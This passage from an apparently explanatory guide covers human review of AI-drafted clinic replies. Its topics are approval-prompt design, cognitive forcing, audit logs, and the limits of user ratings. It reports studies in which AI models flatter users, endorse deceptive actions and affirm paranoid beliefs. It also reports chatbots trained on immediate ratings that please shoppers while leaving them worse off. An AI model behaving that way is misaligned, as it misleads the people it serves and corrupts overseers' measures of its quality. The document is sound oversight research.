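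Surprisingly, people with standing rules approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about, while people who had to approve everything approved 40%. Part of the gap could be a selection effect, since anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, which left the more permissive people to answer them. But selection can't explain the whole gap, because even counting the automatic blocks, the group with rules stopped only about 40% of all overreach, compared with about 60% in the other group. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the system was already protecting them, but Yan's data can't show why they approved more. The people with rules did not report feeling less in control than the others.

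The study has two limitations. Nineteen of the 35 people with standing rules joined later, without random assignment, although the difference was larger (25.0 points) among those assigned at random. Overreach is also not always a mistake, so the share of overreach blocked does not measure the share of mistakes caught. A traveller may welcome an offer of insurance for 12 dollars, and most participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

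Participants with rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved more, which is a problem for anyone who expects fewer prompts to make people more careful. A session of 18 actions is probably too short for much fatigue to build up, so the study doesn't refute the argument for asking less often, but it doesn't support it either. The rules also didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting them was included.

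At our clinic, "always show me replies about medicines" is an "ask" rule. It guarantees that a reviewer sees the draft, but catching a mistake still depends on the reviewer's attention. "Never answer questions about a child's dose, and refer the parent to the pharmacist" is a decision made in advance, so it works even when the reviewer is tired at the end of a long shift. People seem reluctant to make such decisions. Every private-data action in Yan's study was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known which actions were coming. A clinic has audits of its past drafts, and can use them to look for categories in which a fixed rule would have prevented harm while blocking few useful replies.

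### Making the reviewer think first

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before accepting an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". A reviewer of AI advice might have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait before the advice appears, or type a reason for accepting it.

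Many later studies of AI advice build on the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they had to answer first and could then revise, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two designs.

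When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing designs. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI were right about the same meals 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no strong reason to prefer having people commit to an answer first over simply delaying the advice.

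Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% right, compared with 56%). Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, by about five percentage points on a rough calculation from the averages. In the clinic's terms, the catch rate and the false-rejection rate both went up. If they rose by the same amounts in the worked example, forcing would prevent about 3.2 euros more harm per draft and lose about 1 euro in good answers. The remaining 2.2 euros probably wouldn't cover the reviewer's extra time if the reviewer had to work out an answer from scratch. For a child's dose, where an error might cost 10,000 euros, the net gain would be about 31 euros, which would easily be worth the time.

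Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI a little less and were a little less keen to use it, but these two differences could be due to chance.

Tests with language models have had less clear results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before the final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind one step of the plan, by picking an option or typing their own. Another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

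People asked about assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and people asked the what-if question overlooked the most. This was the only significant difference in missed errors, and it was small (a Cramér's V of 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Neither question differed reliably from the plain button. Reported workload was about the same in all four groups. Users found the what-if question more helpful, so how helpful a question seemed was a poor guide to how well people caught errors.

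An adjusted analysis in the same paper found the opposite result, with people asked about assumptions having less than half the odds of accurate feedback compared with people who only clicked "Proceed". But that analysis also shows people as more accurate on tasks with planted errors, when the raw data show they were less accurate. Someone may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the adjusted result would favour the assumptions question. Until that is settled, the study only weakly supports adding either question to a gate.

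*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested ways of presenting AI advice to people who had already committed to an answer. The 400 participants answered two logic questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars before seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong. Some saw the plain advice, and others saw it with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that argued for an answer without stating it. These changes reduced reliance on bad advice but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of every draft will block more good answers as well as more errors, which helps only when the errors are serious.

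Several forms of forcing also make work harder. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people six deliberately inconvenient chatbots for short writing tasks. One made users draft their own response before the model replied, and another revealed its text for only 15 seconds at a time. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, all six increased workload and time and made people feel that the writing was more their own. The researchers measured how well people remembered the text, which is different from catching errors in it. They concluded that effort helped when it went into the content and got in the way when it went into operating the interface. A physician who had to hold down four keys to read a draft would be spending attention on the interface.

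None of these experiments isolates the effect of typed reasons. Chen and Gero found one likely problem while building a chatbot that refused prompts of fewer than 20 words. Users could easily get round the rule, so the researchers added a check for repeated sentences. A busy reviewer faced with a compulsory text box could likewise type "looks fine" repeatedly. A specific question may work better. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study in which questions that prompted people to reason about an AI's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. However, *Who Does What?* notes that cognitive forcing made automation bias worse in some studies.

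### Uncertainty, sources and highlighted passages

A cue requires less of the reviewer than a forcing step does. The simplest cue is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". According to research summarised in *Is That Clear?*, such a phrase can make people rely less on an answer. This helps only if the phrase appears mainly in wrong answers, which is unlikely with an overconfident model.

Explanations and sources can also make people less likely to question an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that adding either one made participants more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions. Their effects may differ when the answer is wrong, though. *Is That Clear?* reports that explanations can increase reliance, while sources can help people reject incorrect answers. A plausible reason is that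 the model writes its explanation to support its own answer, whereas a source can contradict it.

Reviewers have to read a source to notice that it contradicts the draft. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that participants opened the source in 70% of trials when the answer began with a statement of uncertainty, and in 30% when it didn't. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated. Only six people took part, so these results are only suggestive. The paper also cites earlier findings that a citation can raise trust even when it is irrelevant, and that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations did not support its answers. A gate could save reviewers the click by showing the relevant passage next to the claim. This seems sensible, but these experiments did not test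 it.

Highlighting can show a reviewer where to look. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) asked 148 people to answer questions using AI-written biographies that contained some false statements. They compared highlighting the doubtful passages, highlighting the reliable ones, deleting the doubtful ones, and making the doubtful ones vague ("moved to another country in the 1950s" instead of "moved to Paris in 1950"). Deleting the doubtful passages or making them vague led to higher trust, and participants thought the answers were just as good.

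That may be reasonable for a reader who can't check anything, but it would be a mistake at a confirmation gate, where the reviewer needs to see the doubtful dose. Human annotators had also decided which statements were false, so the labels were better than a working system could produce. Even perfect highlighting can only mark words that are there, so it would not have helped with the two overlooked emergencies in the messaging experiment.

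### Repetition

Computer security researchers have studied ignored prompts for much longer than AI researchers have. Hossain and colleagues cite two field studies from that work. Böhme and Köpsell's 2010 experiment found that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought when it resembles familiar boilerplate, and Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings found that how well a warning works depends strongly on its design. So people can bring habits from other software, and they may accept a confirmation gate that looks like a cookie banner without much thought the first time they see it. Michael and Roesner cite research on app permissions which found that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. The fall in the testers' catch rate over a session of approving an agent's commands is consistent with these findings.

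Varying a warning's appearance might reduce habituation, since people may find it harder to skip something they don't recognise. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* suggests working disclaimers into the conversation so that they become less repetitive and predictable, or showing them only where errors are especially likely, as a good trigger does. A new colour or layout might regain some attention, but it gives the reviewer no new information, and a physician who has to search for the patient's medicine on a rearranged screen will be slower. A prompt that quotes the claim to check already differs each time, and the text that changes is what the reviewer needs to read. Whether this slows habituation is untested.

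The experiments on prompt design were too short to show whether one design's advantage over another lasts. Reviewers made 12 decisions in Hossain and colleagues' study, 18 or fewer in Yan's, and five in Ghosh and colleagues'. An advantage that lasts for 12 decisions could disappear by the thousandth. A clinic could test this by running two designs side by side for several weeks, planting errors throughout, and comparing the share that reviewers catch with each design in the first and last weeks.

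### A prompt for the missed tablet

Suppose the clinic's current prompt reads "AI draft ready for review", followed by the draft ("Yes, you can take two tablets today to make up for the one you missed") and two buttons, "Send" and "Edit". A physician can approve it without seeing what the patient asked or what she takes. The revised prompt keeps the full draft on the screen and puts the following above it:

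| Part | What the reviewer sees | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's question | "I forgot yesterday's heart tablet. Should I take two today?" | Partly tested: the original instruction was in the two best displays of Hossain and colleagues |
| Claim to check | "You can take two tablets today." | Unsafe approvals were 43.3% with exact details and 55.0% without, for agents' actions |
| Evidence | "Prescribed: one tablet a day. Leaflet: do not take a double dose to make up for a missed one." | Unsafe approvals were 32.5% with the instruction and log added; printing the passage itself is untested |
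| Consequence if wrong | "The patient would take twice her daily dose, perhaps within minutes." | Unsafe approvals were 24.2% with the consequence display, but the gain over the log is uncertain |
| Approve, edit, reject | Three buttons of equal size, none selected in advance | Untested as a set of choices |
| Cannot judge | "Send to the duty pharmacist" | Untested |

Without a "cannot judge" button, a reviewer who doesn't know enough to assess a dose has to guess. Approving is the easiest guess, and it would look like a considered approval in the log. The button should send the draft to a named person who can answer the same day, because this patient is waiting to hear about today's tablet. If reviewers use the button often, the clinic is sending those drafts to the wrong people.

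The prompt leaves out the model's explanation because it could make the reviewer more trusting. It also leaves out the model's confidence, unless the clinic has checked that the figure is accurate. The prompt has no forcing step, but for a child's dose the clinic could add one by asking the reviewer to enter the right dose before the draft appears. The evidence for forcing steps comes from experiments in which lay people chose ingredients, so the clinic should measure whether the step works with physicians.

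When the prompt names one claim, such as the dose, the reviewer may check that claim and overlook the rest, such as the patient mentioning chest pain in her second sentence. Showing her full question at the top may help, but no experiment described here has tested this. The software can also pick the wrong claim or the wrong line of the leaflet. If it can tell that the leaflet contradicts the draft, it should have the assistant write a new draft before involving the reviewer.

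### What the log has to keep

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that would show what a reviewer approved, unlike an entry that reads only "Dr Jansen approved". It holds the evidence as the reviewer saw it, the reviewer's identity and credentials, the version of the policy in force, the times, and a digital fingerprint of the approved text, which no longer matches the text if anyone alters a word. If the reviewer edits the text, the record also identifies the change and the versions before and after it.

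The system checks this record before it acts and blocks any text that doesn't match. Ordinary logs don't prevent the software from sending a different version from the one a person approved. The software may reuse an approval for a new case only if the policy and relevant context are the same and the first reviewer's credentials are still sufficient, and it must write a new entry that points back to the original. A clinic that stopped reviewing repeat prescriptions after 200 approvals could reuse those approvals only for new requests that matched an old one. For other requests, it would need an explicit rule that states which cases are covered and what the software checks.

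Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by replaying 271,035 public records of code review, translation and writing assistance. The test shows that software can build and check such records. It involved no live reviewers, so it does not show that better records make reviewers more careful. The log also omits anything the reviewer learned elsewhere, such as in a phone call to the patient.

To measure its catch rate, our clinic would also need to log the drafts that the trigger let through without review, the reason for each rejection or edit, every use of "cannot judge", and a hidden mark on planted errors so that nobody sends them to a patient or counts them as the model's own. If a patient later reports that she took two tablets on the clinic's advice, the clinic can check the log to see whether the leaflet's warning was on the screen when the physician clicked "approve", and if it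 wasn't, the clinic should fix the prompt before blaming the physician.

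## What users' ratings measure

The patient who asked about her missed tablet now has her reply, with a five-star rating scale underneath. How far the clinic can treat her rating as a grade for the advice depends on the form and timing of the question, and on whether she knows enough to answer it. The clinic may be tempted to use the rating this way because it is so easy to collect.

### Choosing a form

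The common forms differ in how much work they require and in what the clinic can learn from them:

| Form | Effort for the patient | What the clinic learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | One tap | Whether she was broadly pleased | How pleased, and why |
| One to five stars | One tap | How pleased she was | Why, and whether her four is another patient's five |
| Choice between two replies | Reading both | Which one she prefers | Whether either is right |
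| Several short questions | A minute or so | Her opinion on separate points, such as clarity | Anything the clinic didn't think to ask |
| Free text | Writing a sentence or more | What she noticed, in her own words | Whatever she didn't think worth mentioning |

Ratings may come from only a small share of users. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) examined 8,880 customer-service conversations at a consumer-goods company. Customers had rated about 6% of them, 432 with a score inside the chat and 105 in a longer survey afterwards. Without knowing how many customers were invited to give each kind of rating, we can't tell whether the survey's length put people off.

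Asking people to choose between two replies removes differences in how generously they use a rating scale, but comparing the replies can be hard. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, abandoned comparisons of long technical answers because the annotators struggled to keep track of small details and often lacked the expertise. The clinic also couldn't safely offer such a choice about doses, since one reply might tell the patient to take a double dose.

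Don-Yehiya and colleagues did measure how much more a comment can be worth than a bare thumbs-down. They took answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, insert an error into each. The same model and another, Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers with different amounts of feedback:

| Feedback given to the model | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
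|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong with it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Simply stating that something was wrong helped, but explaining how to fix the error helped about three times as much. This feedback was more reliable than a real user's would be, because it was written by a language model that had information about where the error was. A real user may also give a thumbs-down because the reply came late or contained unwelcome news.

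### One rating or several

A clinic could ask separately about a reply's tone, its usefulness and the effort involved, which might reveal more than a single rating. Hong and Potteiger tested a version of this idea by having GPT-4.1 read each customer-service conversation and estimate the customer's effort and their satisfaction overall, with the agent, with the outcome and with the product.

The model's overall estimate correlated at 0.65 with the ratings customers gave in the chat. Adding the separate estimates did not improve this correlation. On the conversations where all five estimates were available, the overall estimate alone correlated at 0.67 with the customer's rating, and a combination of all five correlated at 0.65. The estimates for overall satisfaction, agent, outcome and effort were strongly correlated with each other, at 0.84 to 0.94 in absolute value.

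This could mean that a conversation which goes well tends to go well in every respect, or that GPT-4.1 kept its own answers consistent. The study's design can't separate the two explanations. GPT-4.1 estimated the five scores, so the study doesn't show that customers would have given five similar ratings themselves. Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs, whose software produced the scores.

In 83 conversations, the model's estimate of the customer's rating was off by at least two points. In 23 of these, the assistant was fluent and polite but didn't complete the task, and the model's estimate was too high. One customer who asked where to buy a product got general guidance instead and gave a 1, where the model had predicted a 4. These customers knew they hadn't got what they came for, and their ratings reflected a failure that the model's estimates missed.

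In another 29, the problem was still unsolved at the end, but the customer gave a high rating, often because the assistant had passed the case to someone who could help. Similarly, a patient might reasonably give five stars to "I've asked the pharmacist to call you". Some ratings are noise. One customer called the assistant very helpful but gave it a 1, explaining that they had wanted to press something.

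The model's average estimate was 3.62 for the rated conversations and 2.91 for the unrated ones, so a clinic would also have to correct for the patients who don't answer.

People's comments and ratings can differ too, even when they give both at once. *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), another Dimension Labs paper, used 9,961 post-game surveys from baseball fans. GPT models predicted each fan's rating, from 0 to 10, based on the fan's comments. The best combination of model and instructions came within one point of the actual rating 69% of the time, and 86% of its larger errors were underestimates.

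One fan wrote that the game was exciting and the team had won, but complained of a "VERY unpleasant experience" with a vendor. The fan gave an 8, and the model predicted a 4. Hong and colleagues think that fans write about the incidents they remember but rate the whole day. The model may also give complaints too much weight because it learned from reviews where complaints and low scores go together. The data can't fully separate these causes, but a better model may not solve the problem. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 with the same instructions, and the kind of comment mattered far more than the choice of model. The best version's prediction was within one point of the fan's rating for 86% of comments with only positive keywords, but for 44% of those with only negative ones.

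A clinic should not use comments to fill in missing star ratings, or take five stars to mean that nothing went wrong. A patient could give five stars and write, "Lovely quick answer, I took both and felt a bit dizzy." The dizziness matters for safety, but it would not show in an average of the stars.

A form can also force raters to choose between two defensible ratings. A reply that gives the right dose but omits a routine warning could fairly be rated "acceptable" or "needs improvement". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that such cases can distort tests of automated judges, and that how raters have to express their opinion matters.

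Suppose a pharmacist grades 100 replies. For 40 of them, either of two grades is defensible, and she always chooses "acceptable". One automated judge also calls those 40 "acceptable" but gets 10 of the 60 clear cases wrong, so it agrees with her on 90 replies. A second judge gets all 60 clear cases right but splits the other 40 evenly between the two grades, so it agrees with her on 80. Based on agreement, the clinic would pick the first judge, although the second never gave an indefensible grade. Letting the pharmacist tick every grade she considers defensible would avoid this mistake.

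### Ratings before and after the outcome

A patient who rates a reply immediately can judge how it reads, but not yet what happens if she follows it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much ratings change when people learn the outcome. They gave 200 online participants a simulated shopping task, such as buying a television with 8K resolution. Participants had to ask a chatbot about the products' features. They then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the item.

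Half of the participants used a chatbot trained to get good ratings immediately after a conversation, and the other half used one trained to get good ratings after a simulated outcome. A language model played the shopper during the training of both chatbots. In the table, a benefit of −1 means buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 means buying nothing, and 1 means buying the cheapest suitable product.

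| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned items | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received about equally good immediate ratings, although shoppers who used the first would on average have done better to buy nothing. Higher immediate ratings went with greater benefit for the second chatbot, but there was no significant relationship for the first. An immediate rating may therefore be a reasonable guide when a system is aimed at informing people, but fail when training has taught it to please them. This is a serious limitation for an alignment score, which should detect that kind of system.

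The shoppers learned immediately and with certainty whether the television had 8K resolution. Medical outcomes are harder to interpret. If a double dose caused a noticeable symptom in only one patient in 20, the other 19 would have no reason to lower their rating of the wrong advice. A patient who followed correct advice and then fell ill for another reason might give the advice one star.

People can also keep approving of advice after it has harmed them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs up was well below average in conversations where users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements in ways that appeared to conflict with their own values, and many of those users expressed regret. The share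 was above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the conversation. A user who believes in a conspiracy has no bad outcome to be disappointed by while the belief lasts.

Later surveys also miss users who were dissatisfied and left, as *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) explains. In its example, 60% of all users are satisfied, but dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return, so 68% of those surveyed are satisfied. At the clinic, the patients missing from a later survey could include some who are in hospital. Phoning a random sample of patients two days after their replies would reach more of these missing patients than a form that appears the next time they log in.

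### Ratings and expert judgement

A user's rating of an answer and an expert's can move in opposite directions. *Context-Dependent Alignment Failures in AI-Generated Religious Guidance* (Alam, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 60 ChatGPT answers to questions from Muslim Americans. The people who asked the questions rated the answers, and four experts in Islamic scholarship reviewed them independently.

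Afterwards, experts sorted the questions into three groups of about 20. Neutral questions asked for information, for example about horoscopes. Taboo questions touched on subjects such as sex or menstruation. Vulnerable questions expressed distress or moral uncertainty, or had personal consequences. For example, one person with incontinence asked whether God could still love them.

| Type of question | Answers users thought needed improvement | Answers a majority of experts thought needed improvement | Experts' accuracy rating |
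|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 37% | 42% | 92% |
| Taboo | 33% | 78% | 71% |
| Vulnerable | 26% | 87% | 53% |

Users complained least about the answers that experts considered worst. The users' comments suggest why. One woman asked whether she could have an abortion without telling her husband, and praised the answer for its gentle tone and for not shaming her. The experts objected that the answer presented one legal school's position on the first 120 days of pregnancy as settled and left out the husband's rights under Islamic law. Another user planned to recite an Arabic prayer that ChatGPT had provided, but an expert recognised the prayer as a confusing mixture of two versions.

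The groups are small, and the paper counts two experts out of four as a majority. The experts also judged the answers by the standards of traditional scholarship, which not every Muslim accepts. The woman who wanted an answer that left the decision to her may have got one, and it is debatable whether the experts' objections show that she was wrong to like it. A pharmacist's objection that two tablets are too many is harder to dispute. But some of the errors, such as the garbled prayer, would matter by the users' own standards, and the users didn't notice them.

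Alam and colleagues also instructed an automated judge to act as a religious scholar and apply the experts' criteria. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with the expert majority was between 0.56 and 0.64, depending on the type of question, and its kappa with the users was between 0.06 and 0.19. An automated judge could therefore find some errors that users miss, though it also missed some that the experts found.

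Expertise doesn't make a general opinion reliable either. Biro and colleagues also asked the 20 physicians in their messaging experiment what they thought of the drafts. The PcMED Project reports that 90% called them trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate. Only one physician had corrected all four faulty drafts, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent a patient an error.

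A physician could reasonably think well of the drafts as a whole, because 14 of the 18 were sound. But a clinic that asked its staff whether the assistant was safe would have been reassured while errors were going out to patients. Staff opinions about workload can also be unreliable. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that many clinicians who tried AI drafts felt less burdened, although the measured time savings were inconsistent.

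Professionals may also respond to length and tone. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study in which health professionals compared answers by physicians and a chatbot to 195 questions from a public forum. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations, and ratings of "empathetic" or better were 9.8 times as common for the chatbot. Its answers were also much longer, and the study didn't measure whether they would have helped anyone. When pharmacists grade the clinic's audit sample, the clinic should ask them whether the dose is right and what is missing, in addition to asking for an overall impression.

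### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophantic answers are a special problem for ratings because users like the sycophancy that makes these answers bad. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model.

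Talking to a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Yet they rated its answers as higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Their ratings don't include the view of the other person, who may have missed out on an apology because of the advice.

The Claude data suggest that something similar happens in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. When the risk was to beliefs, it most often came from Claude agreeing with what the user already thought. In some conversations, users who suspected that people were watching them described everyday events, such as technical glitches, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

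This comparison can't show that the agreement caused the approval. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply. People who look for reassurance may also rate more generously. But Cheng and colleagues found the same preference in experiments, so the most likely explanation is that users reward agreement.

A patient who writes "I'd feel safer taking two today, is that all right?" will probably be happier with a yes. If the clinic's assistant learned to say yes more often, its average rating could rise while its advice got worse. OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

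### Corrections in the conversation

Users also give feedback without being asked. A patient might reply, "But the leaflet says not to take two." Two research teams have reached different conclusions about how useful such messages are.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message in 109 conversations with chatbots. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In one of the two collections they studied, many users who praised an answer were trying to get a model to break its rules and were pleased that it had complied.

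Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new versions of answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint or from the original question alone. They trained two small models on the new answers and had GPT-4 grade the models' responses to two sets of questions. Including the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. They concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal for training.

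Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the signal is good and that automated judges fail to recognise it. Besides the answers with inserted errors, they collected 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations and had models revise the answers with and without it. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

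They then showed a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the original question and both revisions, and asked which was better. When only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the judge should always have chosen it, but it did so in only 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen3-8B's. The judge seems to have favoured changes in style over corrections to content. Judges also did worse on errors that a model of similar ability couldn't fix without help, probably because a model that can't produce the right answer can't easily recognise it.

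Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a complaint to repair the answer it was about, while Liu and colleagues used complaints to train a model that would answer other people's questions. A correction that suits one user may not suit the next. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model should make that recipe vegan, but it shouldn't learn to make every recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out such personal feedback and kept only about 48% of the feedback they had found.

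The evaluation methods also differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the complaint to the model that checked whether a revision had worked, but a benchmark judge gets only the test question and the answer. Liu and colleagues' results show that this difference matters. Before any training, they compared the new answers using a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. It scored the answer written with access to the complaint higher 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

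Biased judges can't explain the whole disagreement, since GPT-4 graded both sets of questions for Liu and colleagues and feedback helped on only one. They suggest this is because WildBench users state clearly what they want, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows their instructions less closely.

The evidence from real conversations is also weaker than the evidence from inserted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an automated check of whether a revision had solved the problem. Its agreement with human judgements had a kappa of 0.81 for inserted errors but only 0.24 for real feedback, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes on real feedback may be mistakes in the check. On inserted errors, where the check is reliable, the judge still preferred the corrected answer in only 55% of the relevant cases for Gemini 3 Flash, but 81% for Qwen3-8B.

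A complaint therefore seems more useful as a report of a fault in one answer than as general training data or a rating on a scale. If a patient writes that the leaflet contradicts the answer she received, a pharmacist should read the message that day. An automated judge may not recognise that she is right, or she may be wrong, perhaps because she has the leaflet for a different medicine.

### What patients can judge

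Patients can usually tell whether a reply was clear and whether it dealt with their request, because both depend on what they understood and wanted. They can often report later whether the advice worked, if the result is something they would notice. They usually can't judge facts outside their own knowledge, things the reply left out, or harm to other people. The clinic should divide its questions accordingly:

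| What the clinic wants to know | Who should answer | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Was the reply clear? | The patient, at once | "What will you do now?" |
| Did it fit her request? | The patient, at once | "Did we answer your question?" |
| Did it work? | The patient, a few days later | "What did you do, and what happened?" |
| Was the dose right? | A pharmacist with her record | "Is this dose right for this patient?" |
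| Did it leave anything out? | A clinician who reads her message before the reply | "What should the reply have mentioned?" |
| Could it harm anyone else? | A clinician, or staff who study many replies together | "Who else could this advice affect?" |

The first question is what the patient will do, because people can find a reply clear and still misunderstand it. If she answers "take two tablets", the clinic also has a chance to stop her.

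Patients sometimes know more than the table suggests. Someone who has taken the same heart medicine for ten years may spot a wrong dose immediately but not trust her own knowledge. One user in the study by Alam and colleagues had learned to wash seven times after contact with a dog's saliva. ChatGPT told the user to wash once and repeat the ritual washing before prayer. The experts said the user's original understanding was closer to the established rulings, but the user had already decided that this understanding "must have been wrong". The clinic could add a question to its form, "Does this differ from what you've been told before?", and send every "yes" to a pharmacist, regardless of the patient's star rating.

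## Combining confirmations, ratings and automated judgements into one score

At the end of the month, our clinic has 10,000 drafts, a log of its reviewers' clicks, a few patient ratings and an automated judge's grades. It wants one score for how well the assistant behaves. The clicks, ratings and grades are all inaccurate measures of this, but the clinic can correct some of the errors if it does so before combining the figures. The clinic's numbers below are illustrative, except the 13.6% catch rate, which is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped.

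### What an approval is worth

Suppose 2% of the drafts are wrong, and reviewers catch 13.6% of those and wrongly stop 3% of the good ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a draft is wrong once a reviewer has clicked. With *p*, *d* and *f* as before, the chance after an approval is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

and after a rejection it is

*p*·*d* / [*p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*]

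| Catch rate | Chance of an error before the click | After an approval | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 2% | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| 60% | 2% | 0.8% | 29% |

The clinic learns almost nothing from a weak reviewer's approval. A rejection is stronger evidence, since it raises the probability of an error about fourfold, but more than nine in ten rejected drafts are still good.

A score that counts approvals as successes also rewards inattention. The weak reviewers approve 96.8% of these drafts and the better ones 95.9%. Training its reviewers would therefore lower the clinic's score by almost a point, although patients would receive fewer wrong replies.

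In principle, the clinic could work backwards from the share of drafts that reviewers reject:

*p* = (rejection rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

With weak reviewers, this means dividing by 0.106, which magnifies any mistake in the other figures more than ninefold. If the clinic believes *f* is 2.5% when it is 3%, it will estimate that 6.4% of drafts are wrong when the correct figure is 2%. With a catch rate of 60%, the same mistake gives an estimate of 2.9%.

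Rejections are more useful for finding errors than for counting them. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, they reject 414 of the 10,000 drafts. An expert who reads those 414 will find 120 errors, compared with about eight in a random sample of the same size.

### Patients who don't rate

Suppose 8,000 of the clinic's 10,000 patients are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied patients and 1% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the clinic gets 160 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, and reports 89% satisfaction instead of 80%. If the two rates were reversed, it would get 80 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, and report 67%.

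Response rates can be this low in practice. In a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on 0.6% of users' messages and in 2% of conversations.

More ratings of the same kind would not help. With a million patients and 18,000 ratings, the clinic would still report 89%, but the usual margin of error would shrink from about five percentage points to half a point. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, describe a real case. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, stayed much closer to the official figure. The researchers split the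 error of such an average into three factors:

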